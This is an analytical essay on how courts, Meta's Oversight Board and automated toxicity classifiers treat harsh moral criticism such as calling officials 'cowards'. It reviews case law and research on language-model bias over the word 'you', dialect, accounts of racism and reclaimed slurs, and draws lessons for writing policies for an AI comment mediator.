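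The other case concerned a taxpayer who ended a letter about deductible court costs by calling the regional finance minister a "left-wing failure". The criminal court decided that the phrase intruded into the minister's personal sphere, but it didn't give detailed reasons for that reading or properly explain why the minister's interests outweighed the taxpayer's.

Ranking these statements by how harsh their words are wouldn't reproduce the results. The word "antisocial" appears in two of the convictions, only one of which stood. Persistence and publicity counted heavily against the blogger, as distortion of the facts did against the other man. A mediator could see repetition and photographs in the thread, but it would have much more trouble noticing that someone had misdescribed a court file.

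However, the overturned convictions are weaker guides than they look, because the Constitutional Court objected to how the criminal courts had reasoned, and a court that balanced the competing interests properly might still convict. They are more useful for identifying unacceptable shortcuts in reasoning than for identifying unacceptable statements.

### A father's "fascist" emails

The order of 11 December 2025 concerns a dispute much like the one about the water. Safferling (2026) recounts in *Zulässige Machtkritik oder strafrechtlich relevante Beleidigung?* that it arose after a school excluded a boy from classroom teaching under its Covid rules. In July 2021 his father, a retired police officer, emailed the school office that he would work to have officials who had supported these "quasi-fascist orders" held personally to account. In September the headteacher wrote to the parents about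 compulsory attendance. The father replied the same day that "people like you" had been the system's greatest supporters in earlier dark times, and that he hoped public offices would be cleansed of fascists more thoroughly next time. A local court fined him €5,600 for two insults, and the regional court in Ulm dismissed his appeal.

The Constitutional Court overturned the decision on both emails, for different reasons. In July the Ulm court had misread "quasi-fascist", which described the orders, and the headteacher hadn't made those. The Ulm court had also cited the "overall context" of an earlier email without saying which passages mattered or why. This matters for a mediator asked to "consider context", because an unspecified context can support almost any reading.

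The Ulm court was entitled to read the September email as a personal attack on the headteacher, but it wrongly called the email calumny and so skipped the balancing. The insult came in a message about rules that affected the man's son, and it was aimed at the person responsible for carrying them out. A proper balancing would have counted in the father's favour that he was criticising someone in power and that the email went only to the school. It would have counted against him that he put the insult in writing and was not in a heated exchange. The Constitutional Court did not decide the outcome and sent the case back to Ulm.

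The judges in the Ulm case reasoned that the father was educated and eloquent, so he could easily have put his criticism differently. The Constitutional Court replied that whether criticism of power is permissible doesn't depend on whether it could have been expressed less drastically. This is especially relevant to software that suggests gentler wording, because a language model can produce a milder version of any comment in a second. If the existence of a milder version counted against the original, no harsh comment would be acceptable.

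FCJP's *Kršenje slobode izražavanja mišljenja pretpostavkom specijalizovanih sudova da su izjave bile uvredljive* (2026) describes a companion case that the court decided five days later. A higher regional court had refused to have a document served on someone because it assumed that the content was insulting. The Constitutional Court upheld the complaint. The regional court had only declined to pass on a message and had punished nobody, which is much closer to what a mediator does when it withholds a comment.

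### How much fact an opinion needs

Calling people "cowards" is a value judgement, which nobody can prove. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, has long held that requiring proof of a value judgement violates free expression. But it also holds that even a value judgement may be excessive if it has no sufficient factual basis.

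The court applied this in *Jerusalem v. Austria* (2001). Susanne Jerusalem, a member of Vienna's municipal council, had described two associations in a council debate as sects with a totalitarian character. Austrian courts treated this as a statement of fact, found that she hadn't proved it, and prohibited her from repeating it. They refused to consider the documents she offered about how the groups worked, which included press articles. The European Court found a violation because her words were value judgements on a matter of public interest and the documents might have shown that they had a basis.

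German law can be more permissive. The Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, said in a March 2026 ruling that the constitution also protects opinions that are "wrong" or unsupported (reproduced in Omnilex, 2026). A publication's disparaging opinion isn't unlawful merely because the research behind it provides too little evidence. The two positions can coexist because the European Court mainly limits what states may restrict, and a state can usually allow more speech.

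The European rule requires grounds but not proof, which matches the idea of legitimate moral criticism fairly well. The resident's charge of cowardice rests on a described act, approving water that they knew was harmful. "The whole department are cowards", on its own, has no visible basis. But a mediator usually can't call for documents as a court can, so it should ask when a basis is missing. The Austrian courts went wrong by demanding support and then not looking at it. A mediator would repeat their mistake if it asked residents for evidence and ignored the attachments.

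### A town that required courtesy

American courts start from a much stronger presumption against regulating speech. The leading case on politeness in local government is *Barron v. Kolenda*, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in March 2023. The town of Southborough let residents address its governing board, but required remarks to be "respectful and courteous, free of rude, personal, or slanderous remarks".

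Louise Barron came to a town board meeting in December 2018 with a sign that read "Stop Spending" on one side and "Stop Breaking Open Meeting Law" on the other. Earlier that year the state's Attorney General had found that the board had broken the open meeting law dozens of times. Barron said the town had been spending "like drunken sailors" and that, although board members were volunteers, "breaking the law is breaking the law". The chair, Daniel Kolenda, accused her of slandering officials and moved to suspend the session. She told him to stop "being a Hitler". With his microphone off, he shouted that she was disgusting and, by her account, threatened to have her escorted out.

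*Barron v. Kolenda* (Kafker, 2023) struck down the code under two provisions of the state constitution. One protects the right to assemble and seek redress "in an orderly and peaceable manner". John Adams drafted that provision with his cousin Samuel after years of extremely rude town meetings about the British king, and Kafker concluded that "orderly and peaceable" doesn't mean courteous.

The other provision protects free speech. To enforce the code, an official had to examine what a person said, so the code regulated content. Massachusetts allows a restriction on the content of political speech only if it is necessary for a compelling public interest and narrowly drawn. Kafker found no compelling need for courtesy, and he found that the code was written "with an extraordinarily broad brush". The code also appeared to discriminate by viewpoint, because it let residents praise the board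 lavishly but not criticise it harshly.

The last objection also applies to rules that aren't openly biased. Kafker noted that a courtesy rule wouldn't favour either view when two groups of residents argue over a tax, although it would still be unlawful in Massachusetts because it regulates content. Between residents and officials, the same rule does favour one view, because almost all the rude remarks will come from people with complaints. A mediator that flags rude comments in a consultation about the water authority will mostly flag the authority's critics, even if nobody intended that.

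A town may still decide when comments take place at a public meeting and how long each person speaks, and it may stop or remove people who disrupt other speakers. It may also limit a meeting to one subject if residents have other chances to raise their grievances. The court left open the question of slander, noting that under US law an official normally has to show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Face-to-face insults likely to provoke immediate violence remain unprotected, but the court called this exception extremely narrow and expects elected officials to hear insults about their work without becoming violent.

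*Democracy, Some Assembly Required* (Kominers and Makarious, 2023) advises towns to rely on time limits, rules against interruption and requirements to stay on topic. As it points out, the court gave little guidance on how far a topic rule can go, or on restrictions of "manner" such as volume. An online consultation could set a closing date and a length limit, give each subject its own page, and stop one person from posting the same comment two hundred times. It is unclear whether a ban on writing in capitals resembles a limit on volume.

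The opinion has limits as a precedent because it rests on the Massachusetts constitution, and because the court had to assume that Barron's account was true when it ruled on her claim against Kolenda personally. Still, the exchange illustrates why people accused in a comment shouldn't decide whether it is abusive. Kolenda called it slander when Barron said that the board had broken the law, although the Attorney General had already established that it had.

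### A "cowardly bot" and a rule about single words

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about content. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations don't. The Board refers to international human rights standards but reviews a private company's rules, so its cases resemble a forum's daily work more than criminal trials do.

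In January 2021, Facebook users in Russia were arguing about protests in support of Alexei Navalny, the imprisoned opposition leader. One user wrote that the protesters in Moscow were mentally slow schoolchildren whom others had "shamelessly used", then called people who had brought their grandparents "morons". A self-described elderly protester replied that many kinds of people had been there and ended by calling the critic a "cowardly bot". The critic reported the comment, and Facebook removed it.

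The Oversight Board's *Pro-Navalny protests in Russia* found that Facebook's moderators had followed the rules when they removed a comment calling another user "cowardly". The rules prohibited "negative character claims" about private adults if the target reported them. The Board concluded that this rule restricted speech disproportionately because it did not consider the political subject, the tone of the discussion or the target's own insults. The comment also lacked common signs of bullying, such as repeated attacks or an imbalance of power.

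Facebook's internal definition of a character claim excluded criminal allegations and claims that were solely about someone's actions. This distinction is sensible, but it can fail in use. If the water officials had counted as private adults and reported the resident, Facebook would have removed the whole comment because it called them "cowards". That would have included "You signed it off anyway", a claim about their actions that the definition was meant to protect.

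The Board recommended that Facebook promptly tell users when a single word or phrase in a longer post had caused its removal, so that they could repost the rest. It also asked Facebook to assess the social and political context before removing character claims about private adults. The notice is by far the easier change, but it wouldn't have satisfied the Board in this case, because the Board wanted "cowardly" restored as well.

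The Board gave weight to the other side's tone, which makes sense in a quarrel between equals but works poorly in a consultation. Officials write calmly as part of their job. If a resident's harsh words were excusable only when the other side had been harsh too, an official could make every critic look like the aggressor by staying polite.

### When an accusation names a whole group

The resident accuses particular people, but many moral accusations describe a pattern, which makes them harder to distinguish from intolerance. The Oversight Board's *Violence against women* (2023) concerns two Instagram posts by one user in Sweden.

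One post contained a recording of a woman describing a violent relationship. The caption gave a helpline number, mentioned the international day against violence against women, and said that "men murder, rape and abuse women mentally and physically – all the time, every day". In the other post, a woman called herself a "man-hater" but said she didn't hate all men and meant that she condemned violence against women. She compared fear of men to fear of snakes, most of which are harmless. Meta removed both posts as hate speech against men.

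Meta's internal guidelines required reviewers to remove unqualified statements about behaviour, which explicitly attribute the behaviour to all or most members of a group. Qualified statements, which use statistics, refer to individuals or describe direct experience, could stay. If the author hadn't made clear which kind a statement was, reviewers had to remove the post by default.

The same two people reviewed the survivor's post seven times and found a violation each time. A software bug created two review jobs, so each of them judged it twice. When the user appealed, one of them confirmed the removal. Then a system for catching mistaken removals sent the post back to both. Their seven verdicts were weaker evidence of a violation than seven independent reviews would have been. Meta reversed the decision after the Board selected the case.

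The Board's majority held that the post as a whole qualified the sentence about men, because it described the men who commit such violence and reassured victims that they weren't alone. The majority also ordered Meta to restore the "man-hater" post, though it found that case more difficult. Meta had given no weight to the speaker's statement that she didn't hate all men, which the Board thought essential to understanding the rest.

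Some members dissented on both posts. They considered "men murder, rape and abuse" women "all the time, every day" plainly an unqualified statement about men, and thought calling oneself a man-hater expressed contempt. Some of these dissenters wanted the "man-hater" post to stay down, while others would have restored it despite the violation because it posed no risk of imminent harm.

A literal reading has some merit. Meta argued that asking reviewers to guess what someone is "really saying" invites bias. The majority's approach must also work for groups that its supporters feel more protective of. A post that said "Immigrants rape women all the time", followed by a helpline number and a survivor's story, would have many of the same contextual cues. The majority could answer that it protected such criticism only where the post doesn't create an environment of intimidation or promote violence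 offline. That is reasonable, but people would then disagree about what counts as intimidating.

The members also disagreed about whether to consider how common violence against women is worldwide when interpreting the sentence. Some thought this was relevant, while others thought it would draw the Board into contested theories about power. The majority didn't rely on it, because the text of the post was enough. A mediator should also rely on the full text of a comment where it can, since that doesn't require it to settle a sociological dispute.

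### What became of the recommended exception

The Board asked Meta to state in its public rules that people may condemn and raise awareness of gender-based violence. Meta said it already allowed this, but the Board found no clear guidance on it in the public policy or the instructions to reviewers. In its reply, *First Bundled Case About Violence Against Women* (2023), Meta accepted the recommendation "in part" and promised to consider ways to state the allowance publicly. It added that second reviews go to a different person by default, except when capacity is short.

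The policy Meta published in February 2024 still had no such exception. The company rewrote the policy on 7 January 2025 and renamed it *Hateful Conduct*. As it stood in late November 2026, it didn't contain the exception either. The nearest provision lets people share someone else's hateful speech to condemn or report it, which doesn't cover a woman describing violence in her own words.

The rewrite changed how the policy applies to the two Swedish posts. Meta had removed the "man-hater" post solely as an expression of hate, and the list of banned statements no longer includes "expressions of hate" or "self-admission to intolerance". Meta could still remove the post, since the introduction still mentions expressions of contempt. The survivor's post gained less protection, because the policy still bans allegations that people of a given sex are violent criminals or sexual predators. Like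 the 2024 version, it exempts groups "described as having carried out violent or sexual crimes", but a reviewer who takes "men" to mean all men could still remove the post.

The changes Meta made that allow the "man-hater" post also allow much else. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) reported that users could now compare women to household objects and call a transgender person "it". Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, noted that the company had deleted its statement that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion". The Board had relied on a similar idea to limit its exception. It had wanted a rule that separated condemnation of violence from contempt for a group, but Meta instead became more tolerant of contempt.

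### From courts to forums

Courts decide whether the state may punish someone, which is usually more serious than a forum's decision not to carry a comment. The father in the school case faced a fine of €5,600, whereas a resident whose comment is removed can usually post it somewhere else. US free-speech law restrains the government, so a newspaper or residents' association can generally ban insults that no court could punish. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in July 2021 that Facebook may prohibit posts that the law allows, but it required Facebook to have objective reasons, inform users about removals, and hear their side before suspending an account.

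A private forum can therefore lawfully ask the resident to remove "cowards", but the court tests don't settle whether it should. They are more useful for deciding what order to ask questions in: first what the comment means in its thread, then whether it is linked to something the target did, and only then how much harm its wording does. The Constitutional Court's point about milder wording also applies whatever the threshold. A forum can have a rule against insults, but it can't have a rule against every comment that could have been worded more nicely, because nearly any comment could be.

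Balancing is the part of these tests that transfers worst to an AI mediator. Three courts considered the father's emails before the Constitutional Court did, more than four years after he wrote them, and that court still didn't settle whether the September email was lawful. The Oversight Board observed that Meta's reviewers often had only seconds to decide. A language model can go through all the considerations that quickly, but the Constitutional Court didn't say how much weight each one should get, so two models could reach opposite results from the same list. A forum therefore has to set some of those weights in advance, when it writes the rule the model will follow.

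A large platform also has less excuse than a small forum for treating its rules as a private matter. The Board cites the United Nations' expert on free expression, who accepts that companies don't have the same obligations as governments but thinks their impact requires them to ask the same kind of questions. A gardening forum that bans all talk of politics hardly restricts public debate, but the same ban might do so on a platform where most of a town discusses its water.

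If a public body runs the forum, the tests apply much more directly. Southborough's code would be an ordinary rule on a private website, but it was unconstitutional because a town enforced it. The tests also apply when software does the moderating. In *PETA v. Tabak* (2024), a US appeals court ruled against the National Institutes of Health, a government research agency that had used keyword filters to hide comments by opponents of animal testing on its social media pages. The agency said the filters kept discussion on topic, but they blocked words such as "animal" and "testing" even though some of its own posts were about animal research.

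A council that buys an AI mediator should expect similar scrutiny of its instructions. An instruction to "remove disrespectful comments about staff" repeats Southborough's code. Instructions to "remove comments that give a private address" or "move comments about parking to the parking page" are much easier to defend. The council also shouldn't let the department being criticized write the instructions or rule on appeals.

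Kafker left public bodies free to encourage civility as long as they don't require it. Software that suggests gentler wording but posts the original if the resident declines would seem to be encouragement. If the software holds the comment until its score falls, the council is requiring courtesy, even if it calls the message a suggestion. Coral's sequence of a warning and then human review falls between these, and a Massachusetts town that used it might have to explain to a judge what the moderator was looking for.

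## Where automated judges misread moral anger

Classifiers and language models label comments based on patterns in the text, and some patterns that are common in abuse are also common in justified complaints. Researchers look for the resulting errors by comparing a model's label with a reference label that human raters gave the same comment, so the results depend on who the raters were and what question they answered.

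### The word "you"

Part of the reason language models over-flag comments containing "you" is the word itself, as Yue and Vance show.

Crowd raters had read each news comment in the study by itself, without the comment it answered. Yue and Vance counted a comment as toxic if at least half its raters had called it toxic or very toxic. They then asked Claude Haiku 5.5 the same question the raters had answered, with the same definitions, and asked the larger Sonnet 5.5 about a 5% sample. The table shows how often each judge flagged comments that the crowd considered non-toxic.

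| Judge | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One crowd rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

The "one crowd rater" is a randomly drawn rater whose verdict Yue and Vance compared with the majority verdict of the comment's other raters. Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, stands in for Perspective.

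The rows differ partly because Haiku flagged more comments overall, 22% compared with the crowd's 7.6%. But when Yue and Vance made seven language models flag as many comments as the crowd did, each model still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more "you"s at least 3.3 times as often as those with none. The pattern also held among comments of similar length, so length doesn't explain it.

To test whether the pronoun was responsible, the researchers built matched pairs of comments that differed only in the pronoun. A fixed rule changed "you" to "they" and "your" to "their", and the models judged both versions in shuffled order. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they".

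Changing "you" to "they" cut Haiku's flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5% among clearly non-toxic replies at least two levels down a thread. The reverse edit raised the rate from 9.8% to 14.6% in similar replies that had contained no "you". Mechanical edits can produce odd sentences, so Sonnet also wrote paraphrases that kept each comment's meaning and politeness. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person.

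The pronoun accounts for only part of the error. In non-toxic comments with four or more "you"s, rewriting every "you" lowered Haiku's flag rate by 12 percentage points, to roughly 39%. That is still about three times the rate for comments that never contained the word. People who write "you" four times are often arguing with someone, and the models may be reacting to that too.

The raters may also have been too lenient. None of them called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, but Haiku flagged it until the pronoun changed, and many people would agree with Haiku. Yue and Vance point out that the pattern is just as strong among comments that no rater marked as toxic or as a subtype such as insult. Haiku flagged 8.3% of these comments when they didn't contain "you" and 42.9% when they contained it four or more times. Missed insults can hardly explain a rise that large, but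 the true error rate is probably somewhat lower than the table suggests.

### Showing the model the conversation

An obvious remedy is to show the judge the parent comment, the one a reply answers. This didn't help Haiku, though it seems to matter a great deal for people. Raters who saw the parent comments called only 1.2% of a set of replies toxic, while the original raters, who hadn't seen them, called 7.2% toxic.

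Yue and Vance compared Haiku's toxicity labels with a crowd's at different reply depths. Deeper replies use "you" more often: some form of the word appears in 23% of non-toxic opening comments and 61% of non-toxic comments six or more replies down. With each level of reply, the toxicity rate falls by 0.12 percentage points by the crowd's labels but rises by 0.93 points by Haiku's. Among replies alone, the difference between the two trends was 1.29 points per level when Haiku was given only the reply, and 1.59 when it was also given the parent comment. A resident who keeps pressing an official for an answer could therefore be flagged more often as the exchange goes on, without getting any ruder.

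The official's tone also made a difference. When the models could see the parent comment, Haiku flagged 73% of toxic replies to civil comments and 69% of toxic replies to toxic ones. Qwen, a smaller open model, flagged 27% and 17%. An official who stays calm can therefore make a critic slightly more likely to be flagged, and the Oversight Board's approach has the same drawback.

When Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, the gap in slopes widened by 0.26 points instead of narrowing. Extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering, widened it by 0.83. Giving Haiku eight labelled examples slightly improved its overall agreement with the crowd but also widened the gap. Asking for a rating from 0 to 100 under Perspective's definition, and flagging only as many comments as the crowd did, removed about two-thirds of the gap.

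The commenters in this study were mostly readers arguing under news articles, so the exact rates can't be assumed to hold in a public consultation. The direction of the bias still matters when people accuse someone directly. "They knew the water was poisoning our kids and they signed it off anyway" makes the same charge as the original, but third-person comments draw fewer flags on average. A mediator with this bias favours talking about the officials over talking to them, although a consultation exists partly so that residents can address them. It may also favour the officials' defenders, who can write that the staff did their best without using the word "you".

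A site could change the pronouns in a comment before scoring it and still publish the original. But with that edit, Haiku caught only 65% of toxic second-person comments, down from 74%, so the site would get fewer false positives but miss more abuse.

### Accounts of racism

Suppose the resident had written, "The council replaced the pipes in the white part of town and told us to boil our water." The sentence has no insult and no "you", but an automated judge could still flag it because of its subject.

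Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024), in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, studied real posts from a neighbourhood social media platform. When users described being targets of racism, five widely used moderation algorithms, including the most recent language models at the time, disproportionately flagged the posts as toxic. Human users also disproportionately flagged them for removal. Vendors have since replaced the models tested, but there is less reason to think the human users have changed.

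*Won't you be my neighbor?* (Lee, 2023), an earlier account of the research, reports that the comparison group was posts about negative experiences unrelated to race. This is a much better test than a comparison with ordinary neighbourhood chat, because a post about a burglary, for example, also describes something bad. Still, a post about racism can differ from one about a burglary in several ways at once. The writer may name a racial group, repeat a slur that somebody shouted, or accuse a neighbour of bigotry. The comparison alone can't separate the effects of these differences.

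Merely naming a group may affect whether an automated judge flags a sentence. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails, which are models that screen a language model's inputs and outputs, on sentences from ordinary web pages. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Alibaba's newer Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively.

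These rates are so high because the team calculated them on sentences that at least one simpler filter had already flagged, so they don't measure how often a guardrail flags a typical mention of a transgender person. The two sets of sentences may also have differed in topic. Qwen3Guard's verdicts overlapped considerably with those of a plain list of sexual words, so some of the difference could come from sentences about sex. Even then, the guardrail could still flag someone who has to describe harassment in order to complain about it.

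Removing such posts also affects people who didn't write them. In a follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues found that just seeing the posts suppressed worsened Black Americans' view of the community and of their own place in it. Lee also reports in a dissertation that onlookers felt more alienated from the platform. A mediator that publicly marks a comment as "removed for toxicity" may therefore harm onlookers as well, but if it removes the comment silently, other residents can't object.

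Lee and colleagues also tried to remedy this by reframing the guidelines that users see. This reduced silencing by people across the political spectrum, so the users who flagged these posts weren't all acting from fixed hostility. Given how Haiku responded to the instruction about "you", a designer should test whether the same wording changes a model's verdicts before relying on it.

### Swearing and polite exclusion

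Toxicity classifiers respond most clearly to rude wording. Oh and Downey (2024), in *Does Algorithmic Content Moderation Promote Democratic Discourse?*, examined how this affected two national debates about abortion. They ran the Perspective classifier on more than 1.8 million tweets from Ireland in 2018 and more than 6 million from the United States in 2020. They used word lists to sort the tweets into uncivil and intolerant ones, and software to guess each author's gender and position on abortion.

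Perspective's scores rose with incivility rather than intolerance. In both countries it gave higher scores to tweets by women and by supporters of abortion rights. Oh and Downey argue that moderating incivility therefore silences people who are angry about injustice and can't or won't be polite about it.

Their method supports a narrower claim. Matching millions of tweets against a lexicon can show which kinds of words go with high scores, but not whether a swear word refers to a minister, a law or the writer's bad luck, or whether an accusation is legitimate. A higher average score for one side isn't necessarily an error, either. If abortion-rights supporters swore more, Perspective was measuring what Jigsaw built it to measure, and the complaint is about its design.

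It isn't clear that they swore more. *Deliberative Qualities of Online Abortion Discourse* (Oh, Elayan and Sykora) studied abortion tweets from the same countries and years and found that incivility and intolerance came largely from the pro-life side. Both findings could be true if a few prolific pro-life accounts wrote most of the uncivil tweets while the typical abortion-rights tweet scored slightly higher. Or Perspective might have reacted to words about sex and women's bodies, in which case the scores were wrong even by Jigsaw's standard.

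In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs*, a decision that had leaked weeks earlier. *Tracking a Year of Polarized Twitter Discourse on Abortion* (2023) found that toxic language rose sharply on both sides after the leak and after the ruling. Conservatives used more hate speech, while liberals were especially likely to use obscenities and insults, most of all around those two events. The research covered over a million users, according to *Analyzing how Americans debate abortion*, an article from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Machine-learning models predicted the users' politics and detected their hostile language, so any errors those models made would affect the results.

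If the pattern is roughly right, a filter for obscenities and insults would have affected liberals more, and one for hate speech would have affected conservatives more. When a forum promises to remove "toxic" comments, neither side can tell from that word which filter the forum means.

Oh and Downey also found that Perspective caught intolerance mainly when a tweet contained slurs or other explicitly hateful terms. It missed many misogynistic, transphobic and homophobic tweets that used humour or civil, quasi-intellectual language. A comparable comment in the water consultation might be, "With respect, families who came here as refugees should have no say in how we run our water."

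Lexicons are poorly suited to counting politely intolerant comments, which may contain no telltale word. The study is evidence that Perspective missed such comments, but it can't be used to estimate how many. Rossini's human coders found that nearly half of intolerant comments were civil, which is a better guide to how common the problem is.

Replacing Perspective won't automatically solve the problem. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes a comparison of seven systems, including Perspective, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some flagged hate speech that others accepted, and they disagreed more for some demographic groups than for others. Those language models date from 2024, and their successors may agree more. But a forum that changes vendors should expect to change which groups it protects, even if its published rules stay the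 same.

### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

A model can also mistake a dialect for anger. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested software that labels emotions in text. The researchers scored 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles for features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, and collected emotion labels for 875 of them. For tweets with many dialect features, the human reference labels came only from African American annotators who spoke the dialect.

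SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets in General American English and 60% of the dialect tweets. The error rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, averaged only about 12%, but it was still 2.8 times as high for dialect tweets. Latimer, a GPT-based model fine-tuned on folk tales and community histories, did only slightly better, with a ratio of 2.6. Adding examples or step-by-step explanations to the prompt barely changed how well the models recognised emotions.

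Profanity seems to be an important cue. In this dialect, "ass" can be just an intensifier, as in "some random-ass bar". Labels from the models and from annotators outside the community depended more on features like this than insiders' labels did. Insiders still identified more anger than outsiders did, so the two groups must have differed partly over which tweets were angry.

SpanEmo's 60% figure warrants some caution because Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present once its score reached 0.05, which makes false positives likely in any dialect, and because each dialect tweet's reference label came from only one or two people. The gap between the dialects is harder to dismiss because it appeared in all four of the better-performing models.

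The errors could also mislead a public body that never deletes anything. Across Los Angeles, the models tended to detect more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). A council that used such a tool to summarise each district's mood in a consultation might conclude that its Black residents were unusually hostile, and discount their comments about the water.

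Researchers have known about a similar problem in offensive-language detection for years. Allen School (2019) reported that in one dataset, 26% of tweets in African American English were wrongly judged offensive, compared with 5% in general American English. The University of Washington researchers responded by changing the rules for the people who labelled the data. That makes sense if a model has learned the mistakes of outside raters, but it assumes that better-informed raters will agree.

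Reclaimed slurs are words that people once used to demean a group and that some of its members now use for solidarity or pride. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts containing a slur that their own community had partly reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. The annotators said whether they would report each post as hate speech, and how their answer depended on whether the post's author belonged to the community.

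Agreement among annotators was very low. The three groups scored 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement on whether to report a post was barely higher when its author belonged to the community (0.18) than when the author did not (0.15). Perspective's scores matched the annotators' judgments poorly. For two of the three slurs, they matched better when annotators assumed that the author was an outsider, which is the wrong assumption about anyone who has reclaimed the word.

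The annotators were a small group recruited through networks for people who work in AI, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that these annotators represent their communities. But the study gives reason to doubt that hiring raters from the right group will produce a single correct label. It may work for some questions, since the three African American annotators in the emotion study agreed quite well about anger, scoring 0.71 on a comparable scale. Judgments about whether a slur is acceptable depend much more on a person's own history with the word.

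The annotators' decisions to report were associated with whether the slur was derogatory and whether the author applied it to themselves. A mediator could ask both questions about a resident who repeats a slur while describing what a council employee shouted at them. A list of banned words would flag the resident's account along with the original abuse.

### What a better model could fix

The error over "you" is a mistake even by Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, because people who apply that definition mostly don't make it. Better models could remove it, but newer models haven't always done better. Detoxify, an older and far simpler classifier, flagged non-toxic comments with "you" 2.9 percentage points more often than those without, compared with 16.3 points for Haiku. Detoxify flagged far fewer comments overall, but a forum that moves from Perspective to a language model and accepts its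 verdicts unchanged could still easily make this problem worse.

A model's errors on dialect depend partly on who labeled its training data. If outsiders label harmless slang as hostile, a model that predicts their labels perfectly will repeat the mistake. People's accounts of racism are even harder to judge because ordinary users also flag them too often. A mediator trained on user reports would silence more of these accounts as it got better at predicting the reports.

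Even a correct toxicity verdict doesn't settle whether a comment is legitimate moral criticism. A perfect toxicity classifier would still flag "You are liars and cowards", because the comment is rude and may make an official who reads it want to leave the discussion. More context or better training data wouldn't change that result, because it follows from the definition of toxicity.

Polite intolerance is a less clear case. Telling refugees that they should have no say is surely "disrespectful" and may well drive them out of the discussion, so a better model could detect more of it under the existing definition. But that model would put the person who wants to exclude refugees in the same category as the resident who accuses officials of poisoning children. A site that wants to treat these two people differently needs something other than a toxicity score.

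The question a model is asked can matter as much as the choice of model. Yue and Vance asked Haiku whether comments from Reddit, the social network Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic, and whether they contained the specific violation that human raters had looked for, such as hate speech or a personal attack. When asked about toxicity, Haiku flagged comments without that violation 11 to 28 points more often if they contained "you". When asked about the specific violation, the difference was 2.9 to 7.8 points. Some of the extra toxicity flags were correct, since an ordinary insult is toxic without being hate speech, but that is also a reason to ask about what a forum forbids.

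Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each sentence, and what harm could come from removing or keeping it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged. The team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and two students are a very small panel, so these aren't general error rates. But the students had to consider the harm of removing each sentence, which a toxicity score doesn't measure.

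Oh and Downey propose that automated moderation target intolerance and hate speech and ignore incivility. That would protect the resident's comment, but it would also leave up repeated personal insults against the technician as long as none concerned her ethnicity or sex. The forum would need other rules for threats or the publication of her address.

They also want systems to take the speaker's identity into account. A mediator usually doesn't know who is speaking, and guesses based on dialect will sometimes be wrong. For slurs, even knowing the speaker's identity would help less than they hope, because Chance's annotators agreed so little about authors from their own communities.

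## Writing the rule the model will follow

Whoever writes a mediator's policy decides many cases before anyone comments. The water comment is a useful test for a draft policy because published definitions of unacceptable speech differ on whether it is unacceptable, and even on which of its two sentences is the problem.

### One comment under three definitions

Under Perspective's definition, the insults make the water comment toxic, and the accusation in the opening sentence hardly matters. Without the insults, the comment would probably pass. But the definition also covers "unreasonable" comments, so a reader who thinks the officials did nothing wrong could still call it toxic, based on an opinion about who is right rather than on the resident's manners.

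The Civic Health Project, one of several groups that reply to hostile comments online, uses a definition of toxic speech that covers the accusation itself. *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* (Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger, 2025) summarises it: toxic speech encourages partisan violence, spreads biased views of opposing groups, uses dehumanising language, or "expresses moral outrage that drives polarization". A polite rewrite wouldn't help the resident much under this definition, because "You approved this water knowing that it was harming our children, and you lied to us about it" expresses the same outrage and could divide the town just as badly.

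The words "that drives polarization" narrow the definition by excluding outrage that everyone shares, but they also make the verdict depend on how popular the accused people are. The same comment would be toxic if the officials had loyal defenders and fine if nobody liked them. A model can't determine their popularity from the text, and popularity has nothing to do with whether they approved harmful water.

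The definition makes more sense for a group that is choosing which comments to answer, because an unnecessary reply does little harm. Schirch and colleagues, who catalogue 25 ways of replying, use an even broader definition that includes "divisive information", meaning politically contested information. The resident's claim would fit that definition once a councillor denied it. If a designer used such a definition in a tool that removes comments, the tool could remove almost any disputed accusation.

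Yue and Vance wrote a narrower question for a set of Reddit threads that human annotators had labelled for abuse. They count a comment as abusive if it attacks, demeans, threatens or expresses hate toward a person, an identity group, or a group with a shared affiliation such as a party or a profession. They don't count disagreement, "criticism of ideas", profanity that isn't aimed at anyone, or "pushing back against abuse".

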